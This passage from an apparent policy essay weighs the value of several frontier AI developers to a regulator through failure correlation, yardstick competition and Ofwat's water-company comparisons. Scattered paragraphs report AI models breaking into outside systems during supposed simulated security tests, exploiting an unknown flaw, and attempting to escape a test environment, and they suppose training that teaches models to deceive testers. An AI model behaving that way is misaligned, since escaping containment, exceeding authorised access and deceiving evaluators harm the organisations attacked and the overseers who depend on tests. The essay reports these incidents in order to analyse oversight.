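The regulator can accept more correlation when the stakes are higher. If a working system is worth 1,000, the second developer adds 210(1 − ρ) and is worth having unless ρ exceeds 0.95. She would still gain a lot by making the developers less alike, since lowering ρ from 0.9 to 0.5 would raise the second developer's contribution from 21 to 105.

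For two developers, ρ is the ordinary correlation coefficient between their failures. For three or more, pairwise correlations do not determine how often all of them fail at once. If two developers depend on the same supplier and a third does not, the third is a better reserve than either of the others.

### What developers share

When several systems fail for the same reason, engineers call it a *common-cause failure*. Frontier developers share many possible causes of failure. All of them train on large parts of the public internet, so a mistake that is widespread there can end up in every model. Their models also have broadly the same design, the transformer, and developers refine them by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. If raters prefer confident answers to correct ones, every developer that relies on them has the same problem.

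Some developers train on a rival's outputs, as Anthropic accuses MiniMax of doing. A model trained this way can pick up the rival model's errors along with its skills. If the original has a dangerous flaw, the copy may have it too.

Chip supply is a different kind of common cause. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes most advanced AI chips, whoever designs them, so an interruption at its factories would delay nearly every developer. Rivals also depend on each other's data centres, as Anthropic does on Google's. A chip shortage would delay new systems and slow existing ones, but it would not by itself make them unsafe.

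Staff who change employers take their working habits and assumptions with them, along with knowledge of what works. Dasgupta and Maskin give the movement of scientists between firms as one reason several teams often make the same discovery. Even news of a success can be enough for others to repeat it. They cite a history of the transistor according to which perhaps 25 organisations could have built one in late 1947 just from knowing it was possible.

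Contact between developers can therefore make each of them less likely to fail while making their failures more alike. Suppose it lowers each developer's chance of failure from 30 percent to 20 percent. If their failures remain independent, the chance that both fail drops from 9 percent to 4 percent. If contact also raises the correlation ρ from 0 to 0.5, the chance that both fail rises from 9 percent to 12 percent. Contact reduces the risk of a joint failure only if ρ stays below about 0.31.

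A shared contractor can also cause developers to fail together. This happened in 2026, when AI models from several developers broke into other organisations' systems during security tests that were supposed to be simulations. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, an outside firm that evaluates models, which had left Meta's model connected to the internet. Google disclosed a similar incident in September. Irregular then confirmed that the breaches at Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic were all part of the same issue, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026).

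The firm had told the developers in late July, but they announced it separately over seven weeks. In the meantime, anyone counting incidents by developer could have mistaken one fault for several independent ones. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that the firm declined in August to say whether other clients were affected. To judge how far developers might fail together, a regulator needs a list of their contractors as well as their accidents.

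The shared contractor explains only part of that year's cluster of incidents. Hamit notes that the attack on Hugging Face was separate and began when OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown flaw. The tests also don't provide a value for ρ, because they were not attempts to produce a usable, safe system. Sharing an evaluator also has advantages, since it avoids paying for the same work twice and results from the same tests are easier to compare.

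### The same wrong answers

Researchers have measured how often AI models make the same mistakes. The largest of these studies, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used existing answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions. For every pair of models, it counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong.

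On the smaller leaderboard, Helm, when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer 60 percent of the time on average. Each question there has three wrong options, so models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. On the larger leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, pairs agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. The same rates would result if one model copied the other's wrong answer about 40 percent of the time on Helm and 34 percent on the Hugging Face leaderboard, and otherwise picked a wrong answer at random.

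Kim and colleagues then looked for what makes a pair of models alike. Models from the same company agreed more often, but on Helm the difference was only about two percentage points. Accuracy mattered more. They estimated that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would agree on about 74 percent of their shared errors. This is a problem for a regulator who relies on separate ownership to produce different systems, especially since frontier developers by definition have the most capable models. One pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, agreed on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

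The 60 percent measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both fail. It is not a value for ρ, which depends on how often both fail in the first place. Kim and colleagues also point out that their measure treats all wrong answers as equal, although some are nearly right and a good model is more likely to choose them. Two good models may therefore choose the same wrong answer independently.

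A second experiment in the same paper comes closer to measuring joint failure. Twenty models from five developers rated 60 résumés for a range of jobs, and each of up to 20 imaginary employers interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 employers chose independently, only 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used one of the models, about 20 percent got none. Some of those shared rejections may have been correct because the applicants were unsuitable. In a related simulation with limited vacancies, employers hired the best applicants when they used each company's latest model. These models' ratings were more alike than those of models picked at random, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

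The highest published correlation comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), but it is less informative than it looks. Spiro asked three older models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro) to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, and 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three models behave like a single forecaster with some noise.

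But Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Subtracting the same outcome from two forecasts by itself makes their errors move together. If two people independently pick numbers between 0 and 1 at random, and half of the events happen, the correlation between their errors is 0.75. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 according to earlier research, but the comparison is fair only if that research measured errors in the same way. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by between 7 and 14 percentage points, which is better evidence of a shared weakness. Spiro suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar model designs as causes, but did not test them.

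*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including newer ones, on 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent.

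Voting among the 15 models did better than 11 of them and almost ten points better than the average one, so it would have helped anybody who didn't already know which model was best. Manrique and colleagues are therefore too harsh in concluding that voting does not help, because the models fail together. But the vote fell far short of what independent errors would allow. Fifteen independent models with the same average accuracy, about 75 percent, would produce a correct majority on about 98 percent of questions.

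The 98.4 percent does not show that the models collectively knew the answers, since at least one of 15 people guessing at random among four options would be right 98.7 percent of the time. Some of the shared failures came from flaws in the test. Several of the hardest questions referred to a document the models had not received, and at least one contained a mistake.

### Telling which system is right

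Someone also has to pick out the right answer among the 15. The earlier calculation, in which a second developer adds 21 percentage points, assumes that the public can always recognise the system that works. If two developers fail independently, both systems are good 49 percent of the time and exactly one is good 42 percent of the time. If people can't tell which one is good and choose by tossing a coin, they get a good system 49 + 21 = 70 percent of the time, the same as with a single developer.

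Let *t* be the chance of choosing correctly when only one system is good. The second developer then adds

*21(1 − ρ)(2t − 1)*

It covers its cost of 10 only if *t* is above 0.74 when failures are independent, or above 0.82 when ρ is 0.25.

For failures that everyone can see, such as an unfinished model or a service outage, *t* is close to 1. A hidden flaw is harder to spot, because a system that behaves well in tests and badly in rare situations may look like the better of the two. So unless a safety regulator also pays for good tests, redundancy helps least against the failures she worries about most.

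Using one AI model to check another does not fully solve this. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers and found that the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. A grader that makes the same mistake as the model it checks marks the wrong answer as right. It also marks down a better model's correct answers to questions the grader itself got wrong. Disagreement between two systems is still a useful warning, and a regulator who cannot tell which is right can hold both back until she knows more.

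### Test answers and safety failures

None of these studies measures whether AI developers' safety failures are correlated. Choosing the same wrong answer about Colombian law is different from breaking out of a test environment or helping someone make a weapon. Safety failures could be more correlated than wrong answers if they come from a training method that every developer uses, or less correlated if they come from one company's rushed testing. Even within the Colombian benchmark, multiple-choice results overstated how reliable the models were. The leading models scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on multiple choice, but none scored above about 0.45 for the factual correctness of its written answers. The multiple-choice results did predict well which models would do best at writing their own answers.

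Software engineers faced a similar question decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer uses the majority result. With three versions, two can outvote one that is wrong, provided that the versions do not fail on the same inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether versions fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from one specification, and each version went through a million automated tests. The engineer Jack Ganssle quotes the paper's finding that, for this program, the data ruled out independent failures at the 99 percent confidence level. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reported that the versions were individually very reliable, but that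 several failed on the same input much more often than independence would predict.

Programs can fail together even if none was copied from another. Suppose that one input in a hundred is hard, and that each program fails at random on a tenth of the hard inputs and on none of the others. Each program then fails once in 1,000 inputs. Two programs fail together once in 10,000 inputs, because both have trouble with the same ones. If their failures were independent, they would fail together only once in a million. AI developers may also fail together because they find the same problems hard, and separate ownership, data and contractors would not remove that common cause.

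The second program still helps in this example, because the pair fails together only a tenth as often as one program fails alone. The experiment started a long argument with supporters of the method. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds that the experiment examined only one aspect of the method, the independence of failures. Redundant programs can still be useful after this result, but their safety can't be calculated by multiplying their failure rates together.

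How much a reserve helps also depends on the kind of fault. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* contrasts physical wear, which breaks machines at different times, with design faults, which may appear in several versions at once. A data centre fire is more like wear. A training method that teaches models to deceive their testers would be a design fault, and a second developer using the same method would offer little protection.

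When failures are very rare, even a small correlation largely determines how often two systems fail together. If each fails once in a million uses and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a trillion uses. If the correlation ρ is only 0.01, they fail together about once in 100 million uses, or 10,000 times as often. Nobody can run enough tests to tell these cases apart. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for software on which lives depend, experiments cannot establish independence at such low failure rates and the other arguments for assuming it are too weak.

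More common misbehaviour is easier to study. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape from a closed test environment in 1.5 percent of runs, in a test designed so that the model could not finish its task otherwise, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*. If a rival's model did so equally often, the chance that both would try to escape on the same task could range from 0.02 percent, if they were independent, to 1.5 percent, if they always failed together. A regulator could find the actual figure by running both models on the same tasks many times and recording the results for each task. Kim and colleagues recommend that leaderboards track correlation in this way, since most already give every model the same questions.

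### Service during a pause

Redundancy can also keep a service running after a developer has succeeded, if the developer or a regulator has to switch off a model already in wide use. A pause in training is easier to handle because customers keep access to existing models. Asianet Newsable reported that in the autumn of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models until it was confident of having better safeguards.

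A single developer may be able to go back to an older model when a new one fails. That works if the fault is new, but not if the older model has it too or if the company can no longer operate. A second developer covers more of these cases. If two services are each unavailable 1 percent of the time and their outages are independent, customers who can use either are without both for about 53 minutes a year, compared with more than three and a half days for customers who depend on one service. If the correlation between the outages, ρ, is 0.1, customers who can use either are without both for nearly ten hours a year.

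If two developers split the market equally and one stops, the other has to double its capacity at once to serve the customers of both. With four equal developers, the remaining three each need a third more. Anthropic already has less computing than its customers want, so it could not take over a large rival's users with the chips it has. The cloud companies that own many of the rival's chips could rent them out again, but moving a model to unfamiliar hardware takes time. Keeping spare chips ready would avoid the delay but add to the duplicated costs.

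Customers whose software relies on one model, such as hospitals, also have to check that another gives acceptable answers before they switch. They can do this in advance and keep both models connected, but that costs more while the first model is working normally.

A working alternative also makes the regulator's threat to shut down a model more credible. If hospitals, banks and government offices all depend on one developer, a shutdown would do so much harm that the regulator may hesitate even with good evidence of danger, and the developer knows this. If a rival is ready to take over, the regulator can stop one developer without stopping everyone's work. But if the danger comes from a method both developers use, the regulator has to stop both or let both continue, so having a second developer doesn't make it easier to act.

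## How comparison reveals what developers know

A second developer can be worth having even if the first never fails, because the regulator can use each to judge the other. If only one company trains frontier models, and it says that a proper round of safety tests costs $200 million, the regulator has little evidence for checking that figure. If another company does similar tests for $120 million, she can ask the first to justify the difference. Judging or paying a firm by the results or reports of similar firms is *yardstick comparison*, which economists usually call yardstick competition. A firm whose results the regulator uses to judge another is a *comparator*.

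### Paying each firm by the others' costs

A regulator who refunds whatever a firm spends gives it no reason to save. If she fixes its price in advance, the firm keeps what it saves, but she has to know its costs to choose a sensible price. The best-known way around this comes from Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, who made each firm's price depend on the costs of identical firms. Armstrong and Sappington (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, describe the scheme for several monopolies that serve separate markets under the same conditions. The regulator does not know how far they could reduce their costs, but she can see afterwards what each one spent. She then applies two rules:

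*price of each firm = average unit cost of the other firms*

*payment to each firm = average spending of the other firms on cutting costs*

Suppose each firm serves 10 units. Each unit costs 20 to serve, and spending *z* on better methods lowers that by √*z*. A firm that spends 25 reduces its unit cost to 15, so its total cost falls from 200 to 150 + 25 = 175. This is the lowest total it can reach. Spending 16 or 36 would bring the total to 176.

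If the other firms all spend 25, this firm receives 15 for each of its 10 units plus a payment of 25, a total of 175 whatever it does. It breaks even if it also spends 25, and loses 25 if it spends nothing. If the others spend nothing, it receives 200 and can make a profit of 25 by being the only firm to spend 25. Either way it keeps everything it saves. It gains nothing by inflating its own figures, because they affect only what the other firms receive.

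The regulator never needs to know the square-root rule. In this model she doesn't need many firms either, because she learns as much from one comparator as from ten identical ones.

Real firms are not identical. Suppose there are three, all equally well run, but one pays 2 more per unit because electricity is expensive where it operates. Its price is 15, the others' unit cost, but its own unit cost is 17, so it loses 20 in total. Each of the others has a price of 16, the average of 15 and 17, and makes an undeserved profit of 10. Shleifer showed that the scheme can allow for differences the regulator can observe. She could see, for example, that Google owns data centres and Anthropic rents them. She would find it harder to tell whether a developer's research costs more because its problems are harder or because its managers are careless, and every developer with high costs would say its problems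 were harder. MiniMax, with its much smaller research budget, would be a poor comparator for OpenAI, so there may be fewer useful comparators than developers.

Firms also learn from each other, which weakens the incentive to improve. Suppose there are two firms, and when one cuts its own unit cost, its rival's falls by half as much. Since the rival's cost determines the firm's price, the firm loses half of each saving. It now does best to spend 6.25 on cutting costs instead of 25. Counting the benefit to both firms, the public would want each to spend 56.25. Methods spread quickly among AI developers, so this is a serious objection to paying them by comparison. It would also apply to safety research, because a developer that published a good way of detecting dangerous behaviour would improve its rivals' safety records and make its own look worse by comparison.

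No public authority sets prices for frontier models, so Shleifer's scheme currently has no direct use in the industry. A government could use it when buying the same work from several developers, such as adapting their models for its hospitals. It would pay each developer the average of the others' costs.

### Comparing what firms report

In that scheme the regulator sees actual costs, but often she has only what the firm reports. *Optimal incentive contracts with multiple agents* (Demski and Sappington, 1984) studied contracts with two agents who each know their own productivity and something about the other's. *Optimal Selling Strategies under Uncertainty for a Discriminating Monopolist* (Cremer and McLean, 1985) gave conditions under which a seller who does not know what her goods are worth to the buyers can still capture the whole gain from the sale. Both papers rely on settings where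 what one party knows helps predict what another knows.

Armstrong and Sappington apply the idea to two regulated firms. In a numerical version, each firm has a fixed cost of 10, which the regulator covers, and a unit cost that is either low or high, which only the firm knows. Each firm may charge a price equal to the unit cost it reports, so a low-cost firm that claims high cost can overcharge and gain 6. If it were the only firm, the regulator would have to either pay it 6 extra to tell the truth or accept the lie. The 6 is an *information rent*, the extra profit or slack that a firm keeps because it knows something the regulator does not.

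Now suppose that the rival has low cost with probability 0.8 when this firm does, and with probability 0.2 when this firm does not. The regulator offers these terms:

- A firm that reports low cost receives 10.
- A firm that reports high cost receives 2 if its rival reports low cost, and 12 if its rival also reports high cost.

A high-cost firm expects 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 12 = 10, which covers its fixed cost. A low-cost firm that lies expects 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 4, because its rival probably has low cost too and will report it. Lying loses the firm 6 and gains it 6, so it does no better than if it had told the truth. If the regulator changes the payments from 2 and 12 to 1 and 12.25, an honest high-cost firm still expects 10, but a liar ends up 0.75 worse off than if it had told the truth. The rival faces the same terms, so as long as each firm expects the other to be honest, both tell the truth,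 and the regulator learns their costs without paying any rent.

The chance that the two firms have the same cost, 0.8 here, is the *same-cost probability*, *s*. It is a different quantity from the failure correlation ρ. Two developers may pay the same price for chips and still fail for unrelated reasons. For any *s* above one half, the payments that just remove the gain from lying are

*payment if the rival reports low cost = 10 − 6s/(2s − 1)*

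*payment if the rival reports high cost = 10 + 6(1 − s)/(2s − 1)*

| Same-cost probability *s* | Payment if rival reports low | Payment if rival reports high | Gain to each low-cost firm if both lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| 0.6 | −8 | 22 | 18 |
| 0.55 | −23 | 37 | 33 |
| 0.51 | −143 | 157 | 153 |

In theory, the scheme works even when the link between the firms' costs is very weak. But the payments then become extreme, because a low-cost firm's forecast of its rival's report hardly differs from a high-cost firm's. When *s* is 0.55, a firm that truthfully reports high cost has to pay the regulator 23 nearly half the time. If the law forbids the regulator to take money from a firm that has done nothing wrong, the scheme works only when *s* is at least 5/7, or about 0.71.

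Another difficulty is that some firms dislike risk. A gamble between −23 and 37 is worth 10 on average, but a cautious firm would accept it only if the average were higher. Demski and Sappington found that risk-averse firms keep a rent from their private information, while firms that are indifferent to risk may earn nothing from it. Faure-Grimaud and Reiche (2003), in *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation*, think this matters little for large companies, because their shareholders spread their money over many investments. They also think large companies can usually bear heavy penalties, and cite California's attempt to have electricity companies charged $9 billion. That example gives their claim little support, because one of the companies, Enron, was already bankrupt.

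The regulator's task is harder when a developer's cost could take more than two levels. Faure-Grimaud and Reiche note that each level must then imply a forecast of the rival's cost that is not a weighted average of the forecasts implied by the other levels. The regulator must also know the probabilities in these forecasts to set the payments. She would have little data to estimate them, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and their costs are mostly secret and change every year.

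### When firms agree to lie

Honesty is each firm's best choice only if the other is honest. Suppose both have low cost and both claim high cost. With *s* at 0.8, each receives 12 from the regulator and 6 from its inflated price. That is 8 more than honesty would earn, a larger gain than the 6 a lone monopolist could get by lying. This reward grows as the link between costs weakens, as the last column of the table shows. The firms can do this without meeting, because once each expects the other to claim high cost whatever the truth, its best reply is to do the same.

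Chong and Huet (2006), in *Yardstick competition, franchise bidding and collusive incentives*, consider two firms that always have the same cost. If one reports high cost and the other low, the regulator knows that the first has lied, because a high-cost firm has no reason to claim low cost. The regulator can fine the liar, but a fine alone doesn't stop the two from lying together, since their reports then agree. Paying a bonus to the honest firm works better. If joint lying earns each firm 6, a bonus above 6 makes honesty the best choice whatever the other firm does. But if the bonus is too large, high-cost firms would claim low cost to win it.

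Repeated dealings make agreements to lie more stable. Suppose costs stay low every year without the regulator knowing, and a firm values next year's money at 90 percent of this year's. Lying together forever is worth 6/(1 − 0.9) = 60 to each firm. A firm that breaks the agreement collects the bonus once and earns nothing extra afterwards, so the bonus must exceed 60 to tempt it. Chong and Huet accept that a bonus this large may be unrealistic. They suggest making firms bid periodically for the right to serve each market, which tempts each firm to take the other's market as well. In their model, this makes collusion harder if the rights last long enough and the firms are moderately patient, but it can help very impatient firms collude.

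Tangerås (2002), in *Collusion-proof yardstick competition*, assumes that firms formally agree to lie before they learn their costs and cannot communicate afterwards. Collusion then harms the public only if the firms can commit to side payments. In this model, collusion also removes the benefit of comparing firms as their private information becomes almost perfectly correlated, because two firms that know the same thing and act together are in effect one firm. Near-identical firms are the easiest to regulate when they do not collude, as the table shows.

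Economists disagree about that limiting case. An earlier version of the paper, *Collusion-Proof Yardstick Competition* (Tangerås 1999), contrasts its conclusion with that of Laffont and Martimort, who found that the cost of collusion vanishes when private information is almost perfectly correlated. Chong and Huet trace the difference to when the firms agree to collude. If the firms already know their own costs by then, each may try to mislead the other, and the regulator can exploit their mistrust.

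AI developers could disguise side payments as ordinary business. For example, Anthropic rents computing from Google and SpaceX, and a change in the rent could compensate either side for a costly report. There is no evidence that any of them does this. An antitrust waiver for safety conversations would also let developers talk after seeing their own test results, which the firms in Tangerås's model cannot do. The regulator could reduce the risk of coordinated reports by collecting them before the developers talk.

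She might also do better to leave the firms some profit. *Collusion under Yardstick Competition* (Potters, Rockenbach and colleagues, 2004) proposes that firms that meet repeatedly are more likely to collude under schemes that leave them less profit for behaving independently. A firm that earns nothing by being honest has little to lose if an agreement to lie breaks down. The paper supports this with an experiment, though a narrow one that tested only two payment schemes. If it is right, a scheme that removes all information rent may fail because it encourages collusion.

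### When the regulator cannot bind herself

A firm that admits to low costs this year may face a lower price next year. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*, and it gives the firm another reason to lie. Suppose costs stay the same for five years and the regulator can set contracts for only one year at a time. A firm that lies in the first year then gains 6 in each of the five years, or 30 in total.

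Comparison can overcome this. Faure-Grimaud and Reiche show that the regulator can get honest reports in the first year by making that year's payments large enough to cancel everything a firm would later gain by lying. With *s* at 0.8, she would charge 30 to a firm that reports high cost if its rival reports low cost, and pay it 20 if the rival also reports high cost. An honest high-cost firm still expects 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 20 = 10. A low-cost firm that lies expects −20, which is 30 less. From the second year onwards she knows both firms' costs and pays them no more than that.

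The first-year penalty is much harsher than before, and it grows with the number of years. If the regulator can sign a five-year contract, she can return to payments of 2 and 12 every year. Faure-Grimaud and Reiche show that such a contract would last even if the two sides could change it by mutual consent, because any change would make one of them worse off. But the contract has to forbid the firm to leave, because a firm that receives 2 a year towards a fixed cost of 10 would otherwise do so.

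A regulator can use comparison before a second developer exists. Suppose there is one developer, with an even chance that a second will enter later, and that the first would gain 6 by lying about its cost. The regulator asks for a deposit of 8 from a developer that claims high cost, and promises to pay back 20 if a second one enters and also reports high cost. With *s* at 0.8, an honest developer gets the 20 with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so on average it recovers its 8. A liar gets the 20 with probability 0.1, so on average it loses 6, which cancels its gain from lying. Faure-Grimaud and Reiche point out that this requires a long-term contract, since a regulator free to change her mind would keep the deposit. The last firm to enter also has no later entrant to be compared with. Still, their model suggests that a regulator could learn much of what two developers would reveal from a single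 developer with a likely entrant.

Comparison can do harm when a firm has yet to invest. Suppose a developer spends 20 on a method that will lower its costs by 30. A regulator who has not committed herself to a price can use its rivals' reports to find the new cost and pay no more than that. The developer would then lose the 20 it spent, so if it expects this, it won't invest. Without a comparator, it could have kept part of the 30 as information rent, perhaps enough to justify the investment. Armstrong and Sappington cite proofs by Dalen and Sobel that the public can be worse off if such a regulator is allowed to use comparison. Faure-Grimaud and Reiche concede that their result does not solve this problem, which is large in frontier AI because developers spend billions on research before they have anything to sell.

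### Hidden safety effort

So far the regulator has wanted to know costs, but she worries more about how carefully each developer tests its models. Paying by cost alone could lead developers to test less carefully. Suppose every firm in Shleifer's scheme also spends 5 on safety tests, which raises its total cost and its income from 175 to 180. A firm that skips the tests still receives 180 and keeps the 5. Once the others skip them too, everybody's income drops to 175, so skipping the tests no longer brings extra profit, and any firm that still runs them loses 5.

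Critics of American Medicare had a similar fear after 1983, when it began paying hospitals a flat rate for each diagnosis, based on national average costs. Tangerås (2002), in *Regulation of Cost and Quality under Yardstick Competition*, cites a survey that found little direct evidence of worse care, but adds that it would be a coincidence if such payments produced the right level of quality. In his model, the regulator also receives an imperfect signal of quality and regulates cost and quality together. Comparison reduces the firms' information rents, and under the best contract the savings go partly into higher quality and partly into greater efficiency. Firms in the model also attract more customers when their quality looks better. This incentive is weaker for AI safety, because an accident may harm people who never used the product, so the regulator would depend more on the quality signal.

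Luck makes any such signal hard to interpret. In *Optimal Incentive Schemes with Many Agents*, Mookherjee (1984) worked out when people's pay should depend on each other's results. According to Armstrong and Sappington's summary, he found that it should whenever the luck affecting them is correlated. If the people dislike risk, comparison completely removes the problem of hidden action only when the correlation is perfect.

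Suppose the regulator expects a careful developer to score 70 on a safety test, but luck adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10. Developers share some of this noise, because the test may be harder than intended or a new attack may work on every model. Let the correlation *r* between developers' noise be 0.8.

One developer scores 55, which is 15 points, or 1.5 standard deviations, below the expected 70. On its own, that could be bad luck. If a careful rival also scored 55, the regulator should attribute 0.8 × 15 = 12 of the missing points to a hard test, which leaves only 3 to explain. If the rival scored 70, all 15 points remain unexplained. Once the regulator accounts for the rival's score, the remaining noise has a standard deviation of only 6, so a 15-point shortfall is 2.5 standard deviations, and she has good reason to send in inspectors.

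Measured by variance, the square of the standard deviation, the noise has fallen from 100 to 36. One comparator has removed 64 percent of it. With *k* equally good comparators,

*share of noise variance removed = kr²/[1 + (k − 1)r]*

| Comparators | Noise correlation 0.8 | Noise correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 9% |
| 2 | 71% | 14% |
| 3 | 74% | 17% |
| 10 | 78% | 24% |
| No limit | 80% | 30% |

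When the correlation is high, the first comparator provides most of the gain. A merger that reduces three developers to two leaves each with one comparator instead of two, and lowers the share of noise removed from 71 percent to 64 percent. A merger of the last two lowers that share to zero. With a correlation of 0.3, the first comparator removes much less noise and extra ones add relatively more, but even an unlimited number would leave 70 percent of the noise, because comparators can remove only the luck that developers share.

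Rewarding a developer for doing better than its rivals also gives it a reason to want them to do badly. If it finds a flaw that affects everyone's models, it can fix its own models and not tell the others. The regulator may therefore prefer to use comparison to decide whom to inspect, and to base any penalty on what the inspectors find.

### What all the developers have in common

The calculation assumed that the rival had been careful. If both developers cut their testing short and both score 55, the regulator will wrongly blame 12 of the 15 missing points on a hard test. The regulator can make the same mistake about a flaw that comes from a method or supplier all the developers use. After the security-test breaches of 2026, a regulator who compared the four developers involved only with one another might have found none of them unusual.

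Correlated noise makes it easier to tell which of two developers is worse, but harder to tell how good they are overall. If each developer's score has a noise variance of 1 and the noise has correlation *r*, the variance of the difference between the scores is 2(1 − *r*), and that of their average is (1 + *r*)/2. When *r* rises from 0 to 0.8, the variance of the difference falls from 2 to 0.4, while that of the average rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The regulator can then rank the two developers much more reliably, but she learns little more about the dangers they share by asking both than by asking one.

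The same arithmetic applies when she asks several developers, or several models, whether a new kind of system is dangerous. If their errors have the same variance and a correlation of *r*, then *n* opinions are worth as much as

*n/[1 + (n − 1)r]*

independent ones. With the correlation of 0.77 that Spiro reported, which probably overstates how alike the models are, three opinions are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Any number of further opinions would be worth no more than 1.3. With a correlation of 0.3, three opinions would be worth almost 1.9.

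A regulator who wants to know whether all developers are falling short needs a standard that doesn't depend on their results. If the minimum score is fixed at 60, two developers that both score 55 will fail. But a fixed minimum would also fail careful developers in a year when the test was too hard, and the test would still miss any danger that nobody had thought to test for.

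## Comparison in practice: water companies and AI safety tests

The government privatised the water industry in England and Wales in 1989 as a set of regional monopolies. Ofwat, the industry's regulator, limits what each company may charge by comparing it with the others. Households cannot choose their supplier, so a merger does not reduce their choice, but it leaves Ofwat with one fewer company to compare. When one sizeable water company buys another, the competition authorities therefore have to decide how much the lost comparator is worth.

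### How Ofwat compares companies

Ofwat sets price limits every five years. For its 2019 review, it used formulas to predict the running costs of a company of average efficiency, given conditions that managers can do little about: the size of the network, how densely people live, how much pumping the terrain requires and how much treatment the water needs. Ofwat then ranked the companies by comparing their actual costs over five years with these predictions. It chose the fourth most efficient company in water, and the third in wastewater, as the standard for the rest.

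Suppose the formula predicts costs of 100 for a company, and the benchmark company spent 5 percent less than the formula predicted for it. The first company's allowance is then 95, even if it used to spend 110. Ofwat estimates that this step cut the industry's allowed costs by about £1.2 billion. If it had used the next company down in each ranking, the cut would have been only £450 million. In Shleifer's scheme the target is the average of the other firms' costs, but Ofwat's target depends on a company near the top of the ranking, so it matters which companies are ranked as well as how many.

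Comparisons determine over 80 percent of the companies' costs and about 70 percent of what customers pay. Ofwat says it cannot readily use foreign companies for comparison instead, because their geography and regulation differ too much.

Ofwat also compares companies' service. A thaw in March 2018 burst pipes and left more than 200,000 customers without water for over four hours. Ofwat found that some companies had prepared well and others badly, so the badly prepared ones couldn't blame the weather as easily as a single company could have. It required four companies to submit action plans checked by outside auditors.

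A company can do well on one comparison and badly on another. South West Water helped set the standard for efficiency in two consecutive reviews, yet it was the worst in the industry for pollution incidents.

Companies also argue that the formulas treat them unfairly. In a dispute over its price limits, South East Water asked for an extra £26 million for costs linked to the scale of its treatment works. It said the formulas might miss these costs. Such claims are hard to judge even in an industry where every company does much the same thing.

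### What the authorities thought one company was worth

In an ordinary merger inquiry, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) considers whether the merger would harm competition. For water companies, the Water Industry Act 1991 requires it to consider whether the merger would "prejudice", or harm, Ofwat's ability to make comparisons. If both companies have a turnover above £10 million, the CMA must open an in-depth inquiry unless it finds no such harm, or finds that benefits to customers outweigh it. Until the law changed in 2014, the in-depth inquiry was automatic.

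A merger can do harm by leaving Ofwat with fewer observations, which makes its formulas less precise. It can also remove one of the best companies, which lowers the standard for all the others.

In 2007 the CMA's predecessor, the Competition Commission, examined the merger of South East Water, which served 1.4 million people, with Mid Kent Water, which served 600,000. The merger reduced the number of companies from 22 to 21. The Commission expected this to make the formulas slightly less precise, which would probably lead to higher price limits throughout England and Wales. It did not expect Ofwat to lose a benchmark company, because both companies were average performers.

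Horncastle and Kumbhakar (2007), in *A liquid market for mergers?*, object to treating a merger as the loss of one company, because it replaces two companies with a new one that might be easier or harder to compare with the rest. When they refitted the formulas with the merged company included, the industry's estimated shortfall from full efficiency changed by only about 0.2 percent. Their consulting firm, Oxera, had advised the buyers, but the Commission also called the harm small.

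The merger went ahead on conditions set out in the Competition Commission's *Notice of acceptance of Final Undertakings*. The two companies had to make a one-off cut to their customers' bills totalling £4 million, or about £2 for each person they served, and accept price limits at the next review that reflected £3.1 million a year of savings from the merger. The less precise formulas applied to every company's customers, so this remedy left out most of the people affected. In a later case, Ofwat (2015) made the same point about price cuts as a remedy.

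The clearest published figures come from the 2015 purchase of Bournemouth Water by Pennon, the owner of South West Water, which reduced the number of companies from 18 to 17. The two merging companies had ranked first and second for efficiency. According to the CMA's *Pennon Group and Bournemouth Water* (2015), the margin of error around Ofwat's cost estimate would grow from 4.90 to 5.08 percent. The increase was equivalent to £6.3 million a year in an industry with wholesale revenues of £5.2 billion. The CMA warned against reading this as a loss to customers, because a less precise estimate may be too low as well as too high.

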